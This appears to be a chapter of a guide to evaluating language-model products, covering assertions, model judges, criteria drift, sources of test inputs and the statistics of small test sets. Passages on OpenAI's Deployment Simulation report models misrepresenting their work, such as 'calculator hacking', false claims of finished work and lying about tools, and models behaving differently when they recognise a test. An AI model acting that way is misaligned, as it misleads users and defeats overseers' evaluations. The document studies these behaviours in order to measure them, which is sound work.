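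The presenters wanted the number of tags to suit the book, but they specified only a minimum and a maximum, so every output could pass even if its number of tags was unsuitable. They then recorded the number of tags in each output and included the average and spread in the report. They also wrote assertions that reject any tag containing a space and require at least one tag from a list of known genres. These assertions are useful but narrow, since the test for spaces would reject "Pride and Prejudice" as a tag but accept "Dracula".

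After the presenters revise the feature's instructions several times, the tags for a review of *Alice in Wonderland* pass every assertion but are still poor. "Overrated" and "pretentious" describe the reader's opinion. "Whodunit" is the wrong genre, and the model apparently took it from a remark about riddles that a character never answers. Code can't easily detect such mistakes, so the presenters use a more capable model, running on Apple's servers, as a judge. Their scoring guide has one measure, tag quality, scored from 1 to 4, with 4 for tags that are "relevant and helpful for browsing". The judge gives every output a 3 or 4.

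The judge gives *Alice* a 3. In its written rationale, it objects to "whodunit" and "detective-fiction" but accepts the reader's opinions because they connect to something in the review. The presenters conclude that the judge applied their guide correctly but that the guide was too broad. They split it into separate scores for relevance, which now requires each tag to describe the book itself rather than incidental details or the reader's reactions, and usefulness for browsing. They also tell the judge that the app is a personal library and give it a list of expected tags for comparison.

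On the next run, the presenters can see from the rationale for relevance what kind of tag is wrong, and from the one for usefulness how the bad tags get in the way of browsing. They now know what to change in the feature's instructions. They show the improvement on one review, which illustrates the method but doesn't establish how often the judge would agree with them on other reviews.

The scores looked fine both when the feature returned eight tags every time and when the judge accepted the reader's opinions. The presenters found the problems by reading the tags.

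### Criteria drift

People who grade outputs often change their criteria as they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs good or bad, and picks the assertions that best match those marks. They watched nine practitioners who had built language-model pipelines use it for up to 40 minutes each. The standard task was to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, excluding hashtags.

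Participants in the EvalGen study added criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and reinterpreted existing ones. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two participants began by rejecting any output with an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to accept an output if most of its entities were proper nouns. The rule about hashtags was ambiguous because some outputs turned "#Nike" into "Nike". One participant wanted Nike left out, while another wanted it included without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same assertion, which only checked for the "#" character.

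Not all of this drift is necessarily improvement. A prompt author who relaxes a rule from "all" to "most" may have realised that the original was too strict, or may have got used to the model's mistakes. Prompt authors can guard against this by writing down the reason for each change and regrading earlier outputs under the new rule, as teachers regrade essays when they adjust a marking scheme halfway through the pile. Regrading also keeps the scores comparable.

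The researchers doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. A 40-minute session can't test whether they would settle, and most participants were working on a task someone else had chosen. But at least five of the nine revised their criteria, even on a task as simple as finding names in tweets. This is good evidence against trying to write a complete list of criteria before looking at any outputs.

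Criteria drift is a particular problem for prompt authors who see few outputs. A firm with full logs can keep adding criteria as it finds new errors. The developer of an app that reports nothing back has to do nearly all of this before release, so they should read more outputs than would otherwise seem necessary, even if they have to invent the inputs. One participant who had chosen criteria before grading anything said EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

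Automatic checks after release count only the kinds of failure that somebody has already named. Suppose customers start forwarding email threads in which a husband wants a refund and his wife wants a replacement. If no criterion covers conflicting requests, the measured failure rate could stay the same while the summaries get worse. A new model can also make new kinds of mistakes, so the prompt author should rerun the old test set and also read a fresh batch of outputs.

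### Criteria from the prompt itself

A prompt already contains some of its author's criteria, and software can try to extract them without access to any user's data. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) observes that developers often respond to a bad output by adding a sentence to the prompt, so the prompt's edit history is a rough record of the errors they have seen. In the paper's example, a prompt that asks for a note recommending a film goes through seven versions. It gains instructions to be concise, to stay within 100 words and to avoid mentioning the user's race or other sensitive attributes, each of which suggests an assertion for checking outputs.

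The researchers studied the prompt edits in 19 pipelines and sorted them into categories, such as instructions to include something, to leave something out or to keep to a certain length. SPADE uses these categories to prompt GPT-4, which turns each edit into criteria in plain language and then into Python functions. Some functions don't test the criterion they were written for. For example, to check that an output avoided unrelated ideas, GPT-4 wrote code that searched it for phrases such as "unrelated".

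The method also produces too many assertions. It generated 106 candidates from the 16 prompt versions of a pipeline that suggests outfits. An output has to pass every assertion, so small error rates add up quickly. If 67 assertions each wrongly and independently rejected 3% of good outputs, together they would reject about 87% (1 − 0.97^67). The result was similar in the outfit pipeline, where 67 assertions that each met the limit for wrong rejections together rejected 88% of the good outputs.

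SPADE therefore uses outputs that people have labelled good or bad to choose a smaller set. It calculates two quantities:

- Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one chosen assertion rejects.
- The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that at least one chosen assertion rejects.

In the experiments, SPADE had to find a small set of assertions with coverage of at least 60% and a false failure rate of at most 25%. One version was also designed to keep assertions that might catch errors missing from the labelled examples. Across nine pipelines with about 75 labelled outputs each, this version had an average false failure rate of about 10%, compared with about 32% when only the assertions that were individually too strict were discarded. Average coverage fell from nearly 100% to 93%, which seems a reasonable trade-off. But the researchers scored the assertions on the same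 outputs SPADE had used to choose them, so SPADE would probably do worse on new outputs.

The EvalGen study by Shankar and colleagues tested whether it helps to have a person choose the criteria, comparing EvalGen with another tool, SPADE. On 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad, EvalGen's four assertions caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. On 84 outputs from a medical pipeline, both tools caught only a third of the bad outputs, although EvalGen needed fewer assertions. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and also graded the outputs, which may have helped it. Even so, neither tool produced assertions that a developer could safely rely on alone.

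*PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) uses single versions of prompts instead of edit histories. It contains 2,087 prompt templates from a public collection run by LangChain, a company that makes tools for building pipelines, and 12,623 criteria, about six per prompt. GPT-4o drafted a list of criteria for each prompt, added any it had missed, and then removed any that were wrong, redundant, irrelevant or hard to check. When people checked the lists for 200 prompts, they added fewer than 0.02 criteria per list on average and removed fewer than 0.2.

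The paper gives examples of good and bad criteria. One prompt specifies no more than five highlights from a financial table, in a professional tone. The limit of five is a good criterion because it is stated in the prompt and easy to measure. "The highlights should be specific" is a bad one because it is vague. The paper also excludes correct grammar and spelling because they aren't particular to the task, although a bank that sent these summaries to clients would surely want to check them.

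The researchers then trained two small open models on part of the dataset and tested them on prompts held back from training. The test measured how closely the meaning of each model's criteria matched the reference list, with 1 as a perfect match. Both small models scored about 0.82, up from about 0.41 and 0.36 before training. GPT-4o scored 0.68 when it wrote its list in one step. However, the reference lists came from GPT-4o's three-step process, so the small models had learned to imitate that process. The researchers acknowledge that their criteria may not capture everything the prompts' developers intended.

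Today's models would probably extract criteria better than GPT-4 and GPT-4o did. But no model can reliably extract a requirement the author hasn't thought of yet. One EvalGen participant, who graded outputs before choosing criteria, found "some rules that aren't included in the prompt". Suggested criteria are still a useful first draft. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well EvalGen's suggestions matched what they wanted, and one said the suggestions helped with writer's block.

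### What working teams do

Few teams follow a procedure as orderly as Apple's. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, at organisations ranging from tiny startups to Fortune 500 companies. Nearly all of them built products on existing models rather than training their own. The researchers identified ten practices:

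| Practice | Practitioners, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Trying the product informally ("vibe checks") | 12 |
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts, such as lawyers | 15 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Turning vague qualities into criteria | 14 |
| Choosing measurements that are practical and easy to explain | 14 |
| Making one-off tests reusable | 11 |
| Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 |
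| Recording and sharing methods | 6 |
| Arguing for evaluation inside the organisation | 10 |

In a vibe check, somebody tries the product and judges whether the outputs feel right. This can be fairly organised. A designer working on a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, judged whether each one sounded like a real person, and entered marks in a large spreadsheet. Another practitioner in effect did error analysis when he wrote down what made him dislike an output and used the list as criteria.

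Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning their results into improvements. At one company, a practitioner asked what the team would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, which measures whether the source documents support an answer. The best reply she got was "we'll monitor for trends". In another case, a tester found a chatbot patronising. The team accepted the criticism but couldn't tell whether to change the instructions about tone, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies. A bad score can come from the prompt, the retrieval step, the model, its settings or a combination of them.

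Van der Maden and colleagues recommend that teams decide in advance how each component is most likely to fail, how they would notice and what they could adjust, and that they then change one thing at a time. Narrow criteria also help. If the support tool's summaries keep naming products that the customer never ordered, the firm can start with the retrieval step, but it can't tell from an overall quality score of 4.6 out of 10 which step to check first.

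Microsoft's teams have far more support, but Nahar and colleagues found many of the same problems there. They did 26 interviews and received 332 survey responses, of which 182 covered work on language-model features. Manual effort was a problem for 76.6% of respondents, ad hoc choice of metrics for 46.5%, and missing or inconsistent evaluation for 36.3%. The later interview study misreports two of these figures, giving 76.6% as the share of effort spent on manual testing and 36.3% as the share of teams with proper evaluation. Fewer than 3% of the people invited to the survey replied, so the percentages may not be typical even of Microsoft.

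About half of the respondents (50.6%) had tried using model judges for subjective qualities, but only 33.8% had tried establishing clear rubrics and scoring methods. Some teams may therefore have given their judges guides as loose as Apple's first one. One interviewee said that privacy rules made responses to commercial customers "eyes off", so the team could not look at them to learn what was working.

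### A stopgap or a necessary adaptation?

Researchers disagree about whether this informal judgement should be replaced. Nahar and colleagues describe manual testing as common but inefficient, and an earlier study of text-generation systems described practitioners as in an "in-between phase", using whatever metrics they could find. On this view, vibe checks are a stopgap until better measurements arrive. Van der Maden and colleagues, however, argue that informal checks may be a necessary adaptation to language models, and that researchers should help people do them more systematically instead of trying to replace them.

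They give four reasons. Benchmark scores for general-purpose models are little help in judging a particular product. Outputs vary, and people can reasonably disagree about which ones are correct. Familiar metrics often don't show what to fix. New evaluation tools can take more effort to learn than they seem to be worth. This last reason applies to the tools available in 2025, and simpler ones could remove it. Disagreement about quality will probably last longer, since no tool can settle whether a chatbot is patronising when its makers and users disagree.

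The interviews show that practitioners value vibe checks (one called them "irreplaceable"), but they don't show that the checks work. Nobody compared the failure rates of products developed with and without them. Several interviewees were also unhappy with their own methods, and one called theirs "not at all scientific". The best evidence that informal reading is necessary comes from criteria drift, because somebody has to look at outputs to discover what is worth measuring.

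That argument supports using a vibe check to find criteria, but not to measure how often a product fails. The support tool's author can read 50 summaries before release and judge them soundly, but nobody will judge the 40,000 that follow each month. The author has to turn whatever they learned from the 50 into assertions and scoring guides that can run without the author. Writing things down is apparently the hard part, since only six of the 19 practitioners described recording their evaluation methods for later use.

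## Where do realistic test inputs come from?

Once a team has settled its criteria, it still needs inputs to test on. If the support tool's makers test it on 300 tidy emails that each concern one product, they won't learn how well it handles the emails customers actually send. Real customers forward long threads, write in fragments, and mention the refund only after three paragraphs about something else. Jacovi and colleagues say that test data must be representative, but before release there is usually no record of real use to draw on.

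The main sources of test inputs, roughly from least to most realistic, are the author's imagination, another model, simulated users, public chat logs, volunteers who try the product early, and recordings of earlier use.

### Cases the author writes

Prompt authors who make up their own test cases know the right answer to each one and can include dangerous cases that rarely arrive, such as the smoking battery. But they tend to overlook the same things in the test cases as in the prompt. An author who never thought about forwarded threads, for example, will leave them out of both.

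In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues criticise traditional safety tests on similar grounds. They add that testers often choose prompts because those prompts are likely to cause trouble. Such a test can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use.

### Cases a model generates

A model can write thousands of test inputs with little effort. If the product answers questions from a set of documents, the usual method is to give the model those documents and ask it for questions. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared such questions with real ones for a Warsaw University of Technology chatbot that tells students about timetables, scholarships and administrative procedures. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and PDFs.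 The researchers also collected 322 questions from 89 students by asking what they had recently needed to know.

| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different pages or documents needed | 165 | 53 |
| No single page or document holds the answer | 0% | 49% |
| Search puts the right page in its top five results | 82–90% | 53–55% |

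One generated question was a full sentence about the administrative requirements for registering for another semester. Students wrote things like "Session end date?" and "Timetable?". Class schedules made up 27% of the students' questions but only 8% of the generated ones, and no generated question fell into the academic calendar category. Students may write less in a survey than when they want help, so the difference in length is probably somewhat exaggerated.

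The third row may matter most. About half of the students' questions needed personal details or live data, or were too vague to match to one page. The model wrote the generated questions from the documents, so the documents always contain an answer, and the questions never test whether the chatbot admits that it doesn't know. The Cursor customer's question about the logouts may well have had no answer on file.

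The last row covers the chatbot's search for relevant pages. Kucia and Gawlik tried three search configurations, and the best one on generated questions combined matching by meaning with matching by keyword. On students' questions, this combined search found the right page 53% of the time, against 55% for the same database without keywords, and took 2.7 seconds per question instead of 1.6. The researchers call this an inverted ranking, which is a little strong, since the gap in accuracy is three questions out of 165. But a team that relied on the generated questions would still have chosen a slower system that was no more accurate.

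van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, report a more encouraging result. They compared generated and human questions on four collections of documents, two of them from internal assistants at the software company Pegasystems, with about 100 questions of each kind per collection. When they changed how many passages the search step returned, both kinds of question ranked the settings in much the same order. When they changed the model that wrote the answers, the two rankings often disagreed, and some were reversed. The systems also did consistently worse on the human questions.

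One possible reason for the disagreement is that generated questions favour some models' style. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports such a bias in tests of search systems, where those built on GPT-4 did better if GPT-4 had also written the queries or judged the results. With some care, a prompt author can therefore use generated inputs to compare settings of one pipeline, but shouldn't use inputs from one model to choose between that model and its competitors. Generated inputs also seem to be easier than real ones, so they don't give a believable failure rate.

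### Simulated users

The support tool reads each email once. A chatbot also has to handle follow-up messages, and its author can test this by having a second model play the customer. The author gives the second model a goal, such as changing a flight, and runs a conversation between the two.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave 165 airline and retail tasks from the τ-bench benchmark to 451 people and 31 user simulators. All of them dealt with the same customer-service agent, a model that can look up and change bookings and orders. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in as many as 77.8% with simulators. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49%. Simulators tended to supply names and order numbers at the start, and when something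 went wrong they often politely tried another approach where a person would have complained. The people were playing a role too, so real customers with their own money at stake might be even harder to serve.

Averages can hide some of these errors. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks from the same benchmark five times each with a simulator. They picked three tasks at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five, so the agent's average with the simulator was 50%. Its average with participants in the United States was close, at 45%, but the results differed more within individual levels. The agent succeeded with 31% of people on the tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and with only 39% on those where it had succeeded three times out of five. Chance may explain part of this, since an agent that fails a task five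 times through bad luck will tend to do better on later attempts.

The agent also succeeded with 51% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, a difference that a test with one simulator would have missed. In a separate comparison on all 115 retail tasks, replacing the model that played the customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67% to 76%.

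Simulators can also react to the wrong things. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) had simulators write the user's next message in 1,777 real conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while a simulator built on GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each. It mostly objected when the assistant was wrong, even if the assistant was agreeing with the user. When the assistant endorsed one user's mistaken claim about black holes, the real user repeated the claim, but the simulator corrected it. Simulators built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 came close to the real difference between challenges and endorsements, but they pushed back far more often overall than real users did. Models labelled these reactions, so the exact percentages are less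 certain than the contrast between simulators.

Telling the simulator more about the person it is playing can make it less realistic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations across 16 subjects. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when it played "a human user" and 2,102 when given a persona to suit the task. Personas also made the simulators' disclosures about themselves less like those of real users. Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt based on their own findings, which made some of the simulator's habits more human but lowered its overall resemblance to people.

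Training on real conversations produces more realistic test inputs, up to a point. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) at the telecoms company Orange trained small models on nearly 88,000 technical support chats. In 333 comparisons, volunteers rated whole conversations from the best model almost as realistic as real ones, but a classifier told the two apart 98% of the time. Its accuracy was 78% on single customer messages, where guessing would give 50%. A model judge would have been a poor guide to realism. It gave customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini without this training 4.98 for coherence and real customers 4.52, although the volunteers found GPT-4o-mini's conversations the least realistic.

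For most prompt authors, simulated users are good for finding conversations that break the product and for rerunning those conversations after a fix. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing widely with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, some easy and some hard, to check whether the main conclusions hold.

### Public logs and beta testers

Public chat logs contain messages from people who wanted something. Researchers built the best-known one, WildChat, by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published without their names. The original version has a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a newer one runs to July 2025. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that conversations people volunteer to share may not represent more sensitive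 uses. About 67% of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Beta testers send inputs meant for the product being tested, which a public log can't provide. But they are volunteers too, and are probably more patient and more interested in the product than later customers. They also know that somebody may read what they write. The shops that agree to try the support tool early might be the ones with the best-organised inboxes. A company's own staff are even less typical. Anthropic's employees used Claude Code every day and still missed the bug that affected idle sessions.

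### Replaying recorded conversations

The most realistic inputs are the ones people have already sent to the product. In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method that uses recorded ChatGPT conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. Williams and colleagues give the details, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is a shorter account.

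The method has five steps:

1. Software removes account identifiers and identifying details from recent conversations.
2. The researchers pick user messages at random. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
3. The candidate model writes a new reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named yet, and model judges with fixed instructions count the known kinds. The share of replies that a judge flags is the forecast.
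5. After release, the researchers run the same judges on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees, Enterprise customers and the API. The results therefore mainly describe people chatting with ChatGPT. They tell prompt authors much less about their own pipelines, since most products call a model through an API.

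The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as harassment, invented facts and false claims to have finished work. They registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main analysis uses these revised forecasts, which the team finished when GPT-5.4 was already in use.

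Across the releases, the median forecast of how often a behaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. If the support tool's makers had forecasts of this quality and expected 200 bad summaries a month, an error of that size would put the real number at about 133 or 300. Half of the forecasts would be off by at least that much.

This is still a good result for such rare events. But it shows only that the judges' count before release predicts the same judges' count afterwards. A judge that misses half of all harassment will probably miss about half both times, so the forecast will look accurate.

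### How much better is replay than a simpler forecast?

Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with two simpler methods. The first was OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The set covers only disallowed content, such as hate and extremism. In 13 cases, the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with smaller changes, Deployment Simulation was correct in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

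The second method was to reuse the previous model's rate, assuming nothing would change. This was much harder to beat. Deployment Simulation came closer for only 11 of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, and its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

OpenAI stresses large changes because they matter most in deciding whether to release a model. That is reasonable, but nobody knows before release which rates will change. If the simulation shows a behaviour doubling, developers have to decide whether to believe it, and OpenAI acknowledges that occasional large errors make this harder.

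OpenAI says forecast errors at the extreme end are roughly ten times the typical one. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a better guess.

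To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using GPT-5.4. Both the model and the conversations were now right, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. The simulation was the main source of the largest errors. The researchers suspect that the software they used to run the model differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since dealt with this. The rest of the error arose because people bring different conversations to a new model. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

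A prompt author can do the same check on a small scale. The support tool's makers could replay last week's emails through the current pipeline and see whether the failure rate matches last week's. If it doesn't, the replay differs from the product in some way. For example, the retrieval step might be looking up each customer's current orders, while the original summary used the orders as they stood on the day the email arrived.

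OpenAI did not expect these experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, so it still uses adversarial tests to look for rare and severe failures. An author who replays 2,000 emails will miss failures that are far more common than that. There is also little evidence about how many unknown failures a replay audit would miss. Replay would have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but the researchers established this afterwards, and calculator hacking was the only new misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

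Replay is harder when the model uses tools, because the files and websites it consults may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the developers want to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. They showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation of each session and asked which was real. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after the researchers gave the imitating model more information, including the original session and the code as it stood at the time.

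### When models recognise a test

Another advantage of replay is that the inputs don't look like a test. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it will in use. OpenAI reports that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Evaluation awareness can also grow during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares early and late versions of a model from one training run, between which the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%.

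Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model reasons about how somebody will check or score it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

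Replayed conversations were close to real ones on all three measures. The format of the traditional tests often revealed that they were tests, as with an exam-style question or a request for a file named solution.py. These tests included a mathematics contest and several sets of programming tasks, which hardly resemble ordinary chats, so the contrast in the first row partly reflects which tests the researchers chose. OpenAI notes that many of its own traditional tests use real traffic and don't have this problem.

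Recognising a test when asked is also different from thinking about it unprompted. The separate GPT-5.2 classified nearly all the mathematics contest problems as tests, but the researchers found no sign in the model's own reasoning that it suspected its alignment was being tested.

Evaluation awareness is probably a smaller problem for a tool that summarises emails than for a test of whether a model will deceive its developers, though the studies here did not examine such narrow tasks. Still, it takes little effort to keep customers called "Test User" and orders numbered 12345 out of a test set.

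### Authors with no traffic to replay

A new product has no recorded conversations, and the author of an existing one may not be allowed to read them. To test whether public data could fill the gap, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Although the WildChat conversations were two or three years old, using them to predict which of two models would misbehave less gave the right answer in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

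WildChat was least useful where people's use of AI has changed most. Sheahan and Carroll picked out six categories that seemed most connected with agents, such as lying about tools and promising to work in the background, and the errors in these were about 37 times as large as in the others.

WildChat would probably not serve a narrow product as well as it served ChatGPT. WildChat and ChatGPT's own traffic overlap a great deal because both come from people using a general assistant for all sorts of purposes, but WildChat probably contains very few emails from customers to clothing shops. The failures also differ, since harassment can occur in almost any conversation, while the support tool can misstate a customer's request only when it has a customer's email to summarise.

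A narrow product's traffic can also change suddenly, for example if the support tool's makers signed up a chain of pharmacies. Even in ChatGPT, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next.

In other respects, replay should be easier for the support tool than for ChatGPT. The customer writes the email before the tool reads it, so nobody has to guess how the customer would have answered a different summary. The model also takes no actions on live systems. OpenAI tested replay on ChatGPT and on its employees' coding sessions, so it is an open question whether these differences would make replay more accurate for the support tool.

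The best evidence here about a narrow product comes from the Warsaw chatbot, where generated questions were a poor substitute for real ones. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions from intended users before release. Without writing reference answers, the developers can then compare the real and generated questions by length, topic, the documents they draw on, and whether the documents contain an answer.

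Many products also take over a job that people were already doing, so real inputs exist before the product does. Shops already had inboxes full of customer emails, so the makers of the support tool that summarises them could test it on several hundred old emails before launch, with the shops' permission and with names and addresses removed. The developer of a phone app that summarises private messages has no such archive. They could pay people to contribute some of their messages, but would have to assume that the contributors had held back the most personal ones.

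## What can a few hundred tests say about a million runs?

Suppose the makers of the support tool pick 300 old customer emails at random, run each through the pipeline once, and find nothing wrong with the summaries. At 40,000 emails a month, the tool will produce a million summaries in about two years. If 1 summary in 1,000 is bad, a test of 300 emails still has a 74% chance of turning up no bad summaries (0.999^300), and the shops will get about 40 bad ones a month. The makers therefore need to know which failure rates a test with no failures rules out.

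### The limit from a clean test

Let *p* be the failure rate and *n* the number of tests. If the tests are independent, so that one result has no influence on another, they all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a clean test unlikely, and statisticians usually reject any rate at which it would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the 95% upper limit, and setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives its value:

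p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the makers can't tell from the test. Supporting their own claim of a failure rate below 1 in 200 takes 598 clean tests. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same limit for software that reads financial documents, and calculates that establishing a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 clean cases. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000, which would take a person 5,000 hours to grade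 at a minute per summary. Even OpenAI's Deployment Simulation has a floor of about one case in 200,000 messages.

A firm that makes several claims has to test each one more strictly. If it tests five claims at the 95% level, it has up to a 25% chance of wrongly passing at least one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* suggests dividing the permitted error among the claims, which here means testing each at the 99% level. The rule of three then becomes roughly 4.6/n, so 300 tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 1.5% on the failure rate for each claim.

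The number of failures to expect in a million runs also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In the safety tests in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Another model, Gemma, produced almost none, but 14.14% of its outputs were classified as failures to refuse. The gap between the models therefore depended on whether the researchers counted only harmful outputs, added failures to refuse, or added gibberish as well.

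### When some tests fail

Most rounds of testing on a real product turn up at least one failure. The standard calculation for this case is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and the formula above is its simplest form. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing control policies that learn by trial and error, gives the number of tests needed to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%: 45 if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. For the support tool's claim of 1 in 200 at 95% confidence, the numbers are 598, 947 and about 1,260.

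The makers have to choose one of these plans before they start. Suppose they test 598 emails, find one failure, and continue to 947, intending to pass the tool if there are no more failures. A tool that fails exactly 1 time in 200 would then have two ways to pass, which would raise its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

The makers are more likely to fix the prompt and rerun the same 598 emails. A clean result would show that the fix works on those emails, and the rerun would be a useful check for regressions. But because they adjusted the prompt to suit those emails, the result no longer puts an upper bound on the failure rate for others. To get that bound, they need emails that played no part in the fix.

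### Repeated runs of the same input

Suppose the makers have only 30 emails, so they run each one ten times and get 300 clean summaries. That is much weaker evidence than clean summaries of 300 different emails. If the tool summarizes an email correctly once, it will probably do so again, so a second run adds less evidence than a new email would.

Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, ρ (rho), between the results of two runs of the same input. If ρ is 0, a repeat is as informative as a new input. If ρ is 1, all the runs of an input give the same result and the repeats add nothing. For *k* inputs with *m* runs each, the variance of the average result is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent tests. Dividing the number of runs by this factor gives the effective number of tests:

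effective tests = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Running 30 emails ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same email, gives as much information as about 55 independent tests (300/5.5). If none fail, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 5%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent tests would give. More repeats would hardly help, because at this correlation 30 emails can never be equivalent to more than 60 independent tests.

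The formula is only a rough guide here because it describes how an average varies. And if nothing fails, the results contain no information about the correlation, so the makers have to guess it. The cautious choice is to count only the 30 emails, which gives a limit of 9.5%.

In practice, the correlation can be high. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 invented office tasks, such as processing a refund, updating an insurance claim or changing a booking. A simulated customer talked to each model, and code then checked whether the company's database had ended up in the right state. Each model tried each task 20 times, making 10,140 runs per model. To calculate the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew tasks at random, keeping each task's 20 runs together.

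Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs, with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. Treating every run as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.5 points and made the result look four times as precise as it was. The 10,140 runs gave only about as much information as 610 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.8.

A developer who wants to know the overall failure rate should therefore test new inputs rather than repeat old ones where possible. Repeats show how consistently the pipeline handles a single input, so they are useful for inputs that matter, such as the email about the smoking battery.

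### Average success and consistency

A failure rate of 5% can describe two very different products:

| | Every input fails one time in twenty | One input in twenty always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 5% | 5% |
| Inputs that pass ten runs in a row | 60% (0.95^10) | 95% |
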